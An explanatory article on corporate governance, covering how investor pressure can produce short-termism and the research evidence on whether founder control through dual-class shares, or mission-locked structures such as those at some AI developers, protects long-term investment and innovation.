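# Founder control and mission-locked governance as protection from investor short-termism

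## How investors press a company for quick results

Founder control and mission-locked governance are ways of organising a company so that outside investors cannot easily change what it does. In some companies, the founders hold special shares that carry most of the votes. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, are the best-known examples. Other companies take a legal form that requires directors to weigh a public purpose alongside profit, or let a trust or nonprofit choose the board. Among leading AI developers, a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

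People who set up founder control or mission-locked governance tend to justify it by saying that shareholders want results soon and important work takes longer. The strength of this argument depends on what shareholders can do to a company and how much harm that does.

### What shareholders own

A share gives its holder a claim on what the company pays out to shareholders and on what remains for them if the company is bought or closes. It also gives a vote on a few matters. It does not give the holder any of the company's property or any right to give orders. Someone who owns 1% of a carmaker can't take a car off the lot or tell the factory what to build. The board of directors has authority over the company's property and operations, and it hires and fires the chief executive.

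Shareholders' main power is choosing the board. In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote and every director stands for election each year, unless the company has a staggered board, where only about a third of the seats come up at a time. Most elections are uncontested because the existing board nominates exactly as many people as there are seats. Shareholders usually vote by proxy, meaning they authorise someone else to cast their votes at the meeting. An unhappy investor can nominate rival candidates and campaign for them, which is called a proxy contest. Shareholders also vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter.

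Directors have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means not putting their own interests first. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and on decent information, even if it turned out badly, so a board that approves a ten-year research programme that fails has little to fear in court. The law therefore gives directors of an ordinary company a fair amount of room to be patient, more than critics of "the duty to maximise profit" usually suppose. They have less room once the board decides to sell control of the company for cash, because Delaware's courts then expect it to get the best price it reasonably can.

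In the United States, the state where a company incorporates sets the rules between its directors and shareholders, wherever the company has its offices. About two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without juries, and so many past rulings that lawyers can usually predict how a dispute will end. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. A company can move its incorporation to another state, as SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

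### Five channels of pressure

The most obvious way investors press a company is by voting on its directors. An activist fund buys a few percent of the shares, announces that the company is wasting money, and tries to win over the pension funds and index funds that hold much of the rest. Boards often settle before a vote, typically by giving the activist a seat or two.

If a company's share price is low, a bidder can bypass the board by offering shareholders more than the market price, buying a majority and installing new directors. Boards have defences that slow this down, but a bidder can run a proxy contest at the same time to elect directors who will drop them. A low share price threatens managers even before a bidder appears. Bernstein (2011), in a draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, cited research linking turnover among managers of listed firms to share performance, and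 other research finding that low share prices make a takeover much more likely.

Shareholders can also sue. Some suits accuse directors of breaching their fiduciary duty. Others follow a sudden fall in the share price and accuse the company of having misled investors beforehand.

Executive pay creates pressure for quick results even when shareholders do nothing. Top executives of listed US companies receive much of their pay in shares or share options that they can sell only from set dates, so they lose money if the price dips when they are ready to sell. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) cites a finding by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen that companies cut spending on equipment, research and advertising when their managers' shares are about to become sellable.

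Finally, investors can refuse to supply new money or attach conditions to it. A company that spends more than it earns has to sell shares or borrow, so this pressure works even on a founder who holds every vote. It hardly works on a company with large profits.

Each protective arrangement blocks some of these channels and leaves others open. Super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, let a founder ignore activists and hostile bidders, but the founder's wealth still rises and falls with the share price. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests and a stated public purpose. This duty changes what plaintiffs can argue in a lawsuit, but shareholders still elect the board, and neither arrangement provides the company with cash.

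### What counts as short-termism

Short-termism here means giving up investments worth more than they cost because they lower near-term profit or the share price. Suppose a research project costs 100 now and returns 160 in five years, and investors could earn 8% a year elsewhere at the same risk. At that rate, the 160 is worth 160 / 1.08⁵ today, or about 109. The project makes the shareholders richer by about 9, so it should go ahead.

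Research spending makes a company's accounts look worse, because US accounting rules require companies to charge most of it against profit straight away. If a company that would have reported a profit of 300 this year spends 100 on research, it reports 200 (ignoring tax). A manager whose job or bonus depends on this year's profit may well refuse to spend the money.

It is less obvious why shareholders, who stand to gain the 9, would put up with this. The usual explanation is that they know less than the manager does. When they see a profit of 200 where they expected 300, they cannot tell whether the company found a good project or its business is getting worse. The manager knows that investors will value the company less if its profit is low, and so invests too little. Asker and colleagues extend a standard model of this kind and show that the manager still underinvests when investors can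 see how much the company invested, as long as they do not know how much it should have invested.

Refusing a long-term project is sometimes the right decision. If the project were riskier and investors needed a 12% return, the same 160 would be worth about 91 today, and they would be right to turn it down. A founder who wants to spend 100 to get back 120 in five years will also call critics short-sighted, even though that 120 is worth about 82 today at 8%. These cases look much the same from outside the company, so researchers have struggled to measure short-termism.

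### Evidence that the pressure is real

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives, most of them in late 2003, and interviewed 20 more. In the survey, 78% said they would give up some economic value for smooth earnings. If the company looked likely to miss its earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value.

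The survey also described a project similar to the 100-for-160 one. It offered a 16% return to a company whose cost of capital was 12%, so it was worth taking. When the company could take the project and still hit the analysts' forecast exactly, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. When taking it meant missing the forecast by 10 cents a share, they put the chance at 59%, and at technology firms the average was 51%. In interviews, executives mentioned fear for their careers more than bonuses, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Among technology executives, 49% thought a missed target made a lawsuit more likely, compared with 22% in other industries.

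Only about one in ten of the people approached replied, and the survey recorded what executives said they would do rather than what they did with real projects. The respondents also included 46 private companies, with no listed shares, that answered much like the rest, which is a bigger problem for anyone blaming the stock market. About 86% of them would cut discretionary spending to hit a target, and they put the chance of taking the value-creating project at 63% if it meant missing the target. The group is small, and private companies have lenders who watch earnings closely. Still, the result suggests that some of this behaviour is ordinary budget discipline that would continue without shareholders watching.

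Asker and colleagues used accounting records from 2001 to 2011 to compare investment by private and listed US firms, pairing each listed firm with a private one of similar size in the same industry. The private firms added 6.8% of total assets a year in buildings, equipment and the like, while the listed firms added 3.7%. The private firms also responded more when their prospects improved. For every 10 percentage points of extra sales growth, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, while the listed firms raised it by about 0.3%, a ratio of 4.4 to one.

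Lazy managers at listed firms, or overexcited owners at private ones, could produce the same gap. But if managers are protecting the share price, the gap should be wider where prices react strongly to earnings news. The three economists found that it was, and that the difference in responsiveness disappeared where prices did not react to earnings. This is the best evidence in the paper that short-termism is the cause.

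Asker and colleagues' finding that listed firms respond less strongly to investment opportunities than private firms does not hold for the largest companies. Of the listed firms in their matched sample, 71% came from the smallest tenth of the market. Listed firms in the largest tenth, where companies the size of Alphabet and Meta belong, responded *more* strongly than the private firms. The data also left out research spending, which is most of what an AI developer would want to protect. Asker and colleagues also cite one contrary study, by Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan, who found no gain in productivity among manufacturers after they left the stock market.

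The published version of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) examines how listing affects a company's research. It compares companies that filed to go public and did so with companies that filed in the same year and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after they list would mislead, since they may choose to list just after a breakthrough, when a decline is likely anyway. Many companies withdraw because the market falls in the weeks after they file, which has little to do with how inventive they are. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq index over the two months after filing to isolate the effect of listing itself.

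Over the next five years, the companies that listed produced as many patents as they otherwise would have, but later patents cited them about 40% less, a standard sign of less original work. In an account of the study for Stanford's business school, Andrews (2013) reports that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after a listing, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The drop was much smaller at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. This matters for founder control because such executives are harder for shareholders to pressure. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because companies choose who chairs their boards, rather than having an outside factor such as the Nasdaq determine it.

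Bernstein found that the newly listed companies used their easier access to money to buy other firms, and bought patents came to make up almost a third of their portfolios. These patents were better than the ones the companies were producing in-house. In *IPOs and Innovation*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, Bernstein (2012) adds that the chance of listing one day may encourage people to found inventive companies, an effect his comparison cannot measure. Some of the lost originality may have moved to other companies.

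### The doubters

In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022), Harvard law professor Mark Roe looked for signs in national figures that short-termism seriously harms the whole economy, and did not find them. Investment in equipment fell more slowly in the United States than in Europe and Japan, where stock markets have less influence. Companies' cash holdings were near a record share of assets despite share buybacks, and corporate research had grown faster than the economy since the 1970s. Roe grants that all of these might have looked better still with less pressure from investors. In *Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022), he argues that effects on particular groups of firms, such as those with activist investors, need not add up to an economy-wide effect, since some of the money that one company pays out goes to younger companies with better uses for it.

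In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan disputes the claim that US companies are sacrificing their future. Critics have said this since about 1980. If they were right, profits should have suffered by 2017, but corporate profits were close to their highest share of the economy since the early 1950s. If listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, venture capital funds, which can wait ten years, should have earned unusually high returns by financing them. Outside the internet boom, they mostly didn't. Investors were also willing to pay for distant profits. More than 180 biotechnology companies listed between 2013 and 2016, and only 4% of them were making money. Kaplan accepts the survey's 78% figure, but replies that the same pressure also makes companies more efficient and that nobody has shown which effect is larger.

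Kaplan gives good evidence against the claim that short-termism is ruining American business, but weaker evidence against the claim that it causes a modest loss. Profits can be high because companies face little competition, and a missed project affects a venture fund's returns only if the fund could have made money from it. Much of the benefit of research goes to people who never paid for it, so losing that benefit wouldn't show up in any fund's returns.

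*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) found that companies which just meet Wall Street's forecasts have slower research growth and less innovation afterwards, while managers who just miss get paid less. In Terry's model of the economy, which is based on those findings, the pressure to meet forecasts benefits shareholders. It raises a firm's value by about 1% because it restrains managers who would otherwise spend in their own interest. Society loses because the pressure also reduces research, which has benefits the firm cannot charge for. Terry estimates that growth is 0.05 percentage points a year slower and social welfare about 1% lower, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?* (2023). Those figures depend on the model, but they suggest how critics and defenders of short-term pressure could both be partly right.

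In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, responded to this worry by proposing to let listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Britain ended its own quarterly reporting requirement in 2014. According to the consultancy Stout, fewer than 10% of British companies then stopped quarterly reports, because investors still wanted them. A 2017 study co-written by Rajgopal, who also co-wrote the finance chiefs' survey, found no significant rise in investment. Because so few companies stopped, the British change is a poor test of whether quarterly reports do harm, but it does show that investors want them even when no rule requires them.

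Founder control and mission locks go further than a change in reporting dates because they take away some of investors' power to insist on quick results. A manager who no longer fears shareholders can approve a project that turns 100 into 160, but can also approve a less valuable one that turns 100 into 120 and still keep the job. It is therefore unclear whether removing the pressure leads to good long-term decisions or only protects the managers who make them.

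## How founders keep control with a small stake

In an ordinary company, founders lose votes as they raise money, because investors want shares in return. On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk says that owning 51% of an ordinary company's shares guarantees control, and around 30% is enough in practice. By the time a technology company is worth tens of billions of dollars, its founders often own much less than 30%.

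Dual-class shares let founders sell most of the company and still hold a majority of the votes. Before it lists, the company writes two classes of stock into its charter, usually called Class A and Class B. Both normally pay the same dividend per share, but a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share typically has ten. The public buys Class A, while the founders keep Class B, often along with early investors and employees.

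### The smallest stake that keeps a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the company's stock, all of it in super-voting shares with k votes each, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The founder's votes are proportional to k × f, and everyone else's to 1 − f. The founder has a majority when

k × f > 1 − f, or f > 1/(k + 1).

If all shares carry one vote, a founder needs more than half of the stock to hold a majority of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs more than 1/11 of the stock, or 9.1%. With twenty votes each, the founder needs more than 1/21, or 4.8%. Voronoi's *More U.S. Tech Companies are Adopting Unequal Dual-Class Voting Structures* reports that twenty-vote shares give insiders at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase 53.5% of the votes.

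The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the economic value. A founder at the ten-vote minimum has a wedge of about 41 percentage points. Elon Musk's wedge is about as wide at SpaceX, where he holds 42% of the value and more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira's *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026).

Founders usually need a larger stake than the formula's minimum, because other people hold super-voting shares too. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, calculated that Mark Zuckerberg had to keep at least 12.8% of Facebook's stock in 2016 to hold a majority of the votes.

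The stake a founder needs for control can shrink without the founder doing anything, because super-voting shares commonly turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder has 100 ten-vote shares, early investors have another 100, and the public has 800 one-vote shares. The founder has 1,000 of the 2,800 votes, or 36%. If the early investors then sell all their shares, those shares go from 1,000 votes to 100, and the founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, a 53% majority.

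### Shares without votes and votes that float

Google and Facebook (now Alphabet and Meta) both listed with ten-vote shares for their founders. The founders' portion of the vote still shrinks when a company issues one-vote stock to pay employees or buy other businesses. Google dealt with this by creating a third class of shares with no votes. In 2016, Facebook also proposed non-voting stock, with shareholders receiving two non-voting shares for every share they held. Zuckerberg could then have sold two-thirds of his holding without losing any votes, which would have cut the minimum stake he needed for control from 12.8% to about 4.3%. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

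Snap, the owner of Snapchat, went further and sold the public only non-voting shares when it listed in 2017. If a fraction n of the stock has no votes and each founder share has k votes, the smallest stake that keeps a founder in control falls to (1 − n)/(k + 1). With 70% of the stock non-voting and ten votes per founder share, that is 2.7%. Snap's two founders each owned about 18% of the company after the listing. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that the founders could reduce their stakes to 1.4% each and still control the company together. Snap did not disclose this to investors in its listing documents.

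Some older companies' charters fix the founding family's share of the votes, regardless of how much stock it owns. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company. Its stake fell from 12% of the stock in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015, but its votes per share rose to make up the difference. The Roberts family has a third of the votes at Comcast with less than 1% of the stock. A charter can instead fix the share of board seats a family elects. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of the board with under 11% of the stock.

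The data-analysis company Palantir has the most elaborate version. Its *Description of Capital Stock* sets out one-vote Class A shares, ten-vote Class B shares, and about a million Class F shares held in trust for its three founders, Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel. At each shareholder vote, the Class F shares get however many votes it takes to bring the founders' total to 49.999999%, so the number of Class F votes rises if the founders sell other stock and falls if they buy more. Other shareholders could outvote the founders only with nearly perfect turnout and agreement.

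Palantir's founders keep this arrangement if they hold at least 100 million shares between them, about 4.2% of the stock on the share count that Palantir (2026) gave for April. A trustee casts the Class F votes as a majority of the founders instructs, and votes against most proposals if no two of them agree. Founders keep this power even if the company fires them. If one dies or withdraws, the others decide, and the threshold falls by roughly 57 million shares for Karp and 31 million for Thiel. If only Cohen remained, he could direct almost half the votes with about 12 million shares, or 0.5% of the company. Anthropic's founders share control through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

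These extreme cases matter because many ordinary dual-class charters also allow control with a small stake. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governing documents of 122 controlled dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks. More than 80% of the companies would let the controller drop below 10% of the stock without losing control.

Some charters contain a sunset clause, which converts the super-voting shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event. A time-based clause might take effect ten years after listing, and some investors want stock exchanges to require one. Other clauses take effect when the founder dies or becomes incapacitated, so that the special votes don't pass to heirs. A third type takes effect when the founder's stake falls below a set floor, but Bebchuk and Kastiel found that the floors were too low to matter much. Snap has such a clause, and its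 founders could each go down to 1.4% without triggering it.

### How common dual-class listings have become

University of Florida finance professor Jay Ritter publishes a yearly count of US listings. In the latest edition, *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), 37 of the 90 companies that listed in 2025 (41%) had dual-class shares, compared with 10% over the whole period since 1980. The 37 included 15 of the 31 technology companies and 22 of the 59 others.

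| Year of listing | Technology companies with dual-class shares | Other companies with dual-class shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1999 | 99 of 2,193 (4.5%) | 327 of 3,946 (8.3%) |
| 2000–2014 | 63 of 780 (8.1%) | 147 of 1,148 (12.8%) |
| 2015–2025 | 162 of 392 (41.3%) | 163 of 884 (18.4%) |

Until 2015, dual-class shares were more common outside technology than in it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) gives two reasons for the rise of founder-run listed companies. Venture capital became so plentiful that founders could raise money without giving up control in a listing, and Google's successful listing in 2004 showed that investors would accept dual-class shares. The growth of private funding fits the timing better, because any effect of Google's example was slow to appear. Only one of 48 technology listings was dual-class in 2006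 and three of 53 in 2014, before the number jumped to 14 of 38 in 2015.

Most of the growth came from founders rather than families or parent companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) reports that the percentage of founder-controlled dual-class firms doubled from 1994–2005 to 2006–2019. Dual-class companies also tend to be large. Adams and Ferreira, whose sample differs slightly from Ritter's, found that they made up about 95% of the market value of technology listings in 2025.

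### The case for control: a vision outsiders cannot value

Controlling a company is expensive for a founder, whose fortune stays tied up in one business. Economists usually explain why founders accept this by pointing to private benefits of control, which are gains that the controller does not share with other shareholders, such as salary, status or a personal project. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Goshen and Hamdani, offers a kinder explanation, which is that many founders want the freedom to carry out a plan they believe will beat the market, even though they cannot prove it to anyone else. If this "idiosyncratic vision" works, all shareholders profit in proportion to what they own.

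Founders and investors tend to clash partway through a project. Suppose the product is a year late and the founder asks for more money. Investors can't tell whether the founder has hit a temporary obstacle, is bad at the job, or knows the project is dead and wants to keep drawing a salary. Even investors who know everything the founder knows may judge the odds differently. No contract can cover every setback, so the outcome depends on who has the final say. Investors who can fire the founder will protect themselves from bad founders, but they will sometimes fire a good one.

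Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted cars to sell at once, but Ford kept refining the design, and they eventually shut the company down. Investors at his second company tired of the same habit and replaced him. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Google's founders gave a similar reason for keeping their votes when the company issued new stock in 2012. They told shareholders that Google's Android phone software had taken more than three years to reach a first handset and another three to catch on.

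The Ford story supports founder control less than it seems to. After investors threw Ford out of his second company, his successor renamed it Cadillac, built the car Ford had designed, and made the company a success. Goshen and Hamdani note this in a footnote, and use the case only to show how much founders value control. The bigger weakness in the argument for founder control is that the famous examples are all founders whose ideas worked.

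Goshen and Hamdani also have reservations about dual-class shares. They think these shares give the founder a lot of freedom but carry a high risk of bad management and self-dealing. They prefer a founder who holds a majority of ordinary shares, and so has the same freedom but personally bears most of the losses from mistakes. They see a place for dual-class shares where investors have great faith in a founder, or where the company is too big for the founder to own half of it.

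### The case against: what a small stake does to decisions

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, worked out how a controller's choices change as the stake shrinks. Say a project has total value V, which includes a private benefit B that only the controller enjoys. Shareholders split the rest, V − B, in proportion to their stock. A controller with a fraction a of the stock therefore gets

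a × (V − B) + B, which equals a × V + (1 − a) × B.

Now let the controller choose between a better project, Y, and a worse one, X, that comes with more private benefit. Comparing the two payoffs, the controller picks the worse project whenever

V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − a)/a) × (B(X) − B(Y)).

The left side is the value lost by choosing badly, and the right side is the extra private benefit multiplied by a number that depends only on the controller's stake. The multiplier is 1 at a stake of 50%, so the controller will not destroy more value than the extra private benefit is worth. It rises to 9 at a stake of 10% and 49 at 2%.

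Suppose project X is worth 100, including a private benefit of 3 to the founder, and project Y is worth 120 with no private benefit. A founder with half the stock gets 51.5 from X and 60 from Y, so chooses Y. A founder with 10% gets 12.7 from X and 12 from Y, so chooses X. Compared with Y, X leaves that founder 0.7 better off and the other shareholders 20.7 worse off.

A founder who sells down to the minimum stake owns 1/(k + 1) of the stock, which makes the model's multiplier exactly k. The founder can therefore be willing to destroy ten times the value of the private benefit with ten-vote shares, and twenty times with twenty-vote shares.

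The same reasoning applies to company size. If owning a division gives the founder a private benefit worth 5% of the division's value, a founder with half the stock will sell it for anything above 105% of its value, while a founder with 10% will sell only above 145%. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies controlled through small stakes to hoard cash and grow too large.

This argument depends on private benefits being large. If two projects offer the same private benefit, even a founder with 2% of the stock picks the better one. Bebchuk and colleagues call a benefit of 3% of a project's value "modest", but for a $10 billion project that is $300 million, far more than most salaries or perks. At very large companies, only something like power, fame or attachment to a grand project is likely to be worth that much to a founder. Bebchuk and colleagues also name two restraints that the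 formula leaves out: courts can punish self-dealing, and a founder who mistreats shareholders will find it more expensive to sell them stock again.

A grand project can be both a vision and a private benefit to the founder. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may put the company at too much risk by pursuing a fanciful idea because it increases the founder's personal impact. Goshen and Hamdani try to separate the two by excluding pride and fame from their definition of vision, but founders themselves may not know whether they are motivated by vision or private benefit.

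A founder's wish to do good with the company's money also counts as a private benefit in this model if shareholders don't share it. The multiplier then describes how much shareholder value the founder would give up for the cause. Critics of dual-class shares see the freedom to make that trade as a defect, but someone who cares more about the cause than about shareholders may see it as the main reason to have such shares.

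### Why a company's age matters

Both arguments can be right about the same company at different times. When a company is young, the founder often knows things about the product that outsiders cannot check, and usually still owns a lot of stock. Twenty years later, investors can judge the business from its results, the founder's original insight may be out of date, and the founder has probably sold or given away shares. For each of Snap's founders, the multiplier was about 4.6 at listing, when he owned 18% of the stock, and would rise to about 70 if his stake fell to 1.4%.

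Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the benefits of dual-class shares fade after listing while the costs grow. Founders will not necessarily give up their extra votes when that happens. Suppose a founder owns 5% of the stock and gets $100 million in private benefits from control, and that switching to equal votes would raise the company's market value by $1.9 billion but end those benefits. The founder's share of the gain would be $95 million, which is less than the benefits lost, so the founder keeps the votes.

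Age is only a rough guide, though. When an old company starts an unproven line of business, its founder is again asking investors to trust a plan they can't yet assess. A time-based sunset clause might end the founder's control at that point.

### What the two arguments predict

More research spending at founder-controlled companies would fit both arguments. Founders with a real vision would spend more on long-term projects, but so would founders who enjoy running a bigger company or have a pet project. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the money produced and whether the other shareholders gained from it. If Goshen and Hamdani are right, the gains should be largest where outsiders know least about the business, and should shrink as the business becomes easier to judge.

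If two founders both have a secure majority of the votes, the one with 5% of the stock is as free to pursue a vision as the one with 20%. The case for founder control therefore gives no reason to expect the first founder's company to do worse. But if there are private benefits to take, Bebchuk and colleagues' model predicts worse acquisitions, more wasted cash and a lower company value as the gap between the founder's share of the votes and share of the stock widens.

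Long tenure among chief executives might also be a sign of entrenchment, meaning that founders or managers are safe from removal even when they run the company badly. Adams and Ferreira found that, of the chief executives in office at the listing, those who later stepped down did so after an average of 3.95 years at dual-class companies and 4.66 years at single-class ones. For founders, the averages were 5.16 and 5.39 years. These figures exclude chief executives still in the job, who may be the most entrenched. Among companies still listed after seven years, 75% of founders who were chief executive at the listing still held the job at dual-class companies, compared with 67% at single-class ones. None of these gaps is large, and founders can give up the job and keep control, as Palantir's rules allow.

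Models differ on whether takeovers are harder when a founder keeps control with a small stake. In Bebchuk and colleagues' model, such a founder turns down good offers to protect private benefits. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner in which separating voting rights from economic ownership makes a sale easier. To take control of an ordinary company, a buyer has to buy a large block of stock from a founder who knows more about its value and may hold out for too high a price. With super-voting shares, the block is smaller, so the founder gains less by holding out.

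The evidence is mixed on whether a small stake makes controlling shareholders more or less likely to give up control. A Swedish study by Cronqvist and Nilsson, cited by Bebchuk and Kastiel, found that companies controlled by families with minority stakes were about 50% less likely to be taken over than other companies. But Bauguess and colleagues, cited by Adams and Ferreira, found that a change of control became more likely after insiders reduced their economic stake and kept their votes. This second result does not show that the smaller stake caused the sale, because insiders who are already thinking of selling may be the ones who reduce their stake.

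## Does founder control lead to more long-term investment?

On average, dual-class companies have spent a smaller share of their assets on research than other listed companies. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) covers 1,151 US companies that had two classes of shares at some point between 1971 and 2022. In their dual-class years, these companies spent an average of 2.4% of assets on research, compared with 4.2% at single-class companies. They also spent less on buildings and equipment, at 7.2% of assets compared with 8.3%.

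These averages don't show that super-voting shares discourage research. According to Adams and Ferreira, family businesses and media companies dominated the dual-class group around 2000, and newspapers need little research and development. Kim and colleagues also count a company that reports no research figure as spending nothing. A fair test would compare companies that would have invested alike under the same voting rules, and these are hard to find.

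### Founders with good prospects can demand more votes

Comparing companies with and without founder control raises what economists call a selection problem. Suppose ten software companies list in the same year. Investors compete to buy into five of them, so those founders can insist on shares with ten votes each. The other five need money badly and accept one vote per share. Five years later, the first group has more patents. The extra votes may have had nothing to do with it, because the strong prospects that attracted investors could also have led to the patents.

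Founders' bargaining power seems to affect who gets control. Adams and Ferreira review work by Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov on nearly 6,000 US listings from 1994 to 2019. Founders were more likely to keep control, and had a wider gap between their voting power and their economic stake, when private investors had more money to put into their industry. From 2006, cloud computing let software and web companies rent computers instead of buying them. These companies then needed less capital and became markedly more likely to list under a founder's control. Among companies with venture capital, founders had less control if the company had gone through more funding rounds.

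Cheap computing and plentiful capital also make it easier to develop new products, so a simple comparison would attribute their effects to founder control. Selection can bias the comparison in the other direction if the founders who most want protection are those who expect to disappoint their shareholders.

### Comparing similar companies

Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016), in *Growth opportunities, short-term market pressure, and dual-class share structure*, used companies' characteristics to estimate how likely each was to have two classes of shares, then compared dual-class and single-class companies with similar odds. The dual-class companies had fewer short-term institutional shareholders, fewer analysts following them and a lower chance of being taken over. Their sales grew faster, and they spent more on research relative to their size.

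The first set of results suggests that dual-class companies face less pressure. The result on research spending is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Jordan and colleagues treat high research spending as a sign that a company has good opportunities to grow, and a company with such opportunities may have chosen two share classes for that reason.

Baran, Forst and Via looked for better evidence of cause and effect by counting patents instead of measuring research spending. They explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (2018) that insiders can decide how much to spend on research but can't decide whether it leads to a patent. They compared dual-class companies with single-class companies that had a similar set of patents pending when they listed. Companies whose insiders had more votes relative to their stake filed more patents, later patents cited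 theirs more often, and their inventions affected a wider range of industries.

In the published version, *Dual-class share structure and innovation* (2023), Baran, Forst and Via also matched companies on their other takeover defences, so the advantage can't come only from keeping bidders away. It was concentrated in companies that were short of money or faced heavy competition, and it depended on having innovative people among the insiders. In the 2018 version, they had looked for executives named as inventors on their company's patents. The advantage disappeared within ten years of listing, compared with about five in the 2018 version.

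Matching on pending patents improves the comparison, but a founder and a few early investors may know how promising an unfinished product is, and no database records that. The fading benefit doesn't settle the matter either. The founder's special knowledge may go out of date, as critics of permanent dual-class shares argue, or the early lead that allowed the founder to get the votes may run out.

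*The innovation effect of dual-class shares* (Cao, Leng and colleagues, 2020) examined patent citations for 362 dual-class firms from 1976 to 2006. It found a significant effect in high-tech sectors, in industries where innovation is difficult, and at companies that faced takeover threats or relied heavily on selling new shares. Shareholder pressure should do the most harm in these settings, so the pattern fits the case for founder control. But a founder who gets extra votes despite needing investors' money is probably unusually impressive, so selection could produce the same pattern.

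### Companies that switched

Researchers can also compare a company before and after it changes its voting rules, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the company, such as its line of business. *Recapitalization of one class of common stock into dual-class* (Dimitrov and Jain, 2006) examined growth and long-run stock returns at companies that switched to two classes of stock, but neither measure shows what the companies invested in.

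Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka that did look at investment, covering 142 such switches between 1978 and 1998. At companies where insiders then sold at least 2% of the stock, capital spending and profits rose relative to the industry. Protection from impatient shareholders is unlikely to explain the increase, because the dominant shareholders already held an average of 47% of the shares before the switch and had little to fear from a hostile bidder. Bauguess and colleagues think these owners had been too cautious because so much of their wealth was in one company, and that they took more risks once they could sell some shares without losing control. The model in which a smaller stake leads controllers to choose worse projects omits this benefit.

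Kim and colleagues studied by far the most switches, with 186 companies that adopted two share classes and 224 that returned to one. They compared each group with companies in the same years and industries that started with the same share structure and kept it. They measured how often other patents cited a company's new patents over the following three years. The table shows the change in citations relative to companies that didn't switch.

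| Years since the switch | Adopted two classes | Returned to one class | Returned to one class, leaving out cases where a founder or controlling family member stepped down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +0.27 | −0.37 | −0.30 |
| 4–7 | +0.36 | −0.71 | −0.49 |
| 8–11 | +0.67 | −0.78 | −0.47 |

The figures are on a roughly logarithmic scale, and they don't convert neatly into percentages because many companies have no cited patents. Most of the gain after adopting two share classes came from companies that started producing cited patents. Eight to eleven years after the switch, a company's chance of having any cited patents in a given year was 12.7 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Kim and colleagues found no reliable increase among companies that would have had cited patents anyway.

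Citations at the two groups of companies moved in parallel before the switch. This is evidence against the simplest kind of selection, in which the companies that switch are those already becoming more inventive. But the parallel trend can't rule out the possibility that founders ask for extra votes because a big research programme is about to begin. Shareholders also have to approve the change, and they are more likely to agree if they like the founder's plans.

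In 15% of the returns to a single share class, founders or controlling family members stepped down at around the same time. Without those cases, the estimated fall in citations from the fourth year onward is 30% to 40% smaller, and none of the figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. Kim and colleagues regard these results as similar to their main ones. Leaving out cases makes any estimate less precise, but the estimates are also smaller, which suggests that some of the damage may come from losing the founder rather than the votes.

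Kim and colleagues also have a different theory of why votes help. Founders may not want to spend years on something that is valuable only inside one company if shareholders can fire them once the work is done. Secure control removes that risk, and in their model founders are motivated partly by the private benefits they expect to enjoy later. So even if the extra votes caused the extra patents, this wouldn't show that shareholders had been short-sighted.

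The theory predicts larger effects in industries whose workers and equipment are hard to use elsewhere. As predicted, citations fell much more in those industries when companies returned to one share class. But when companies adopted two classes, the only clear gain in citations was in the less specialised industries, contrary to the prediction.

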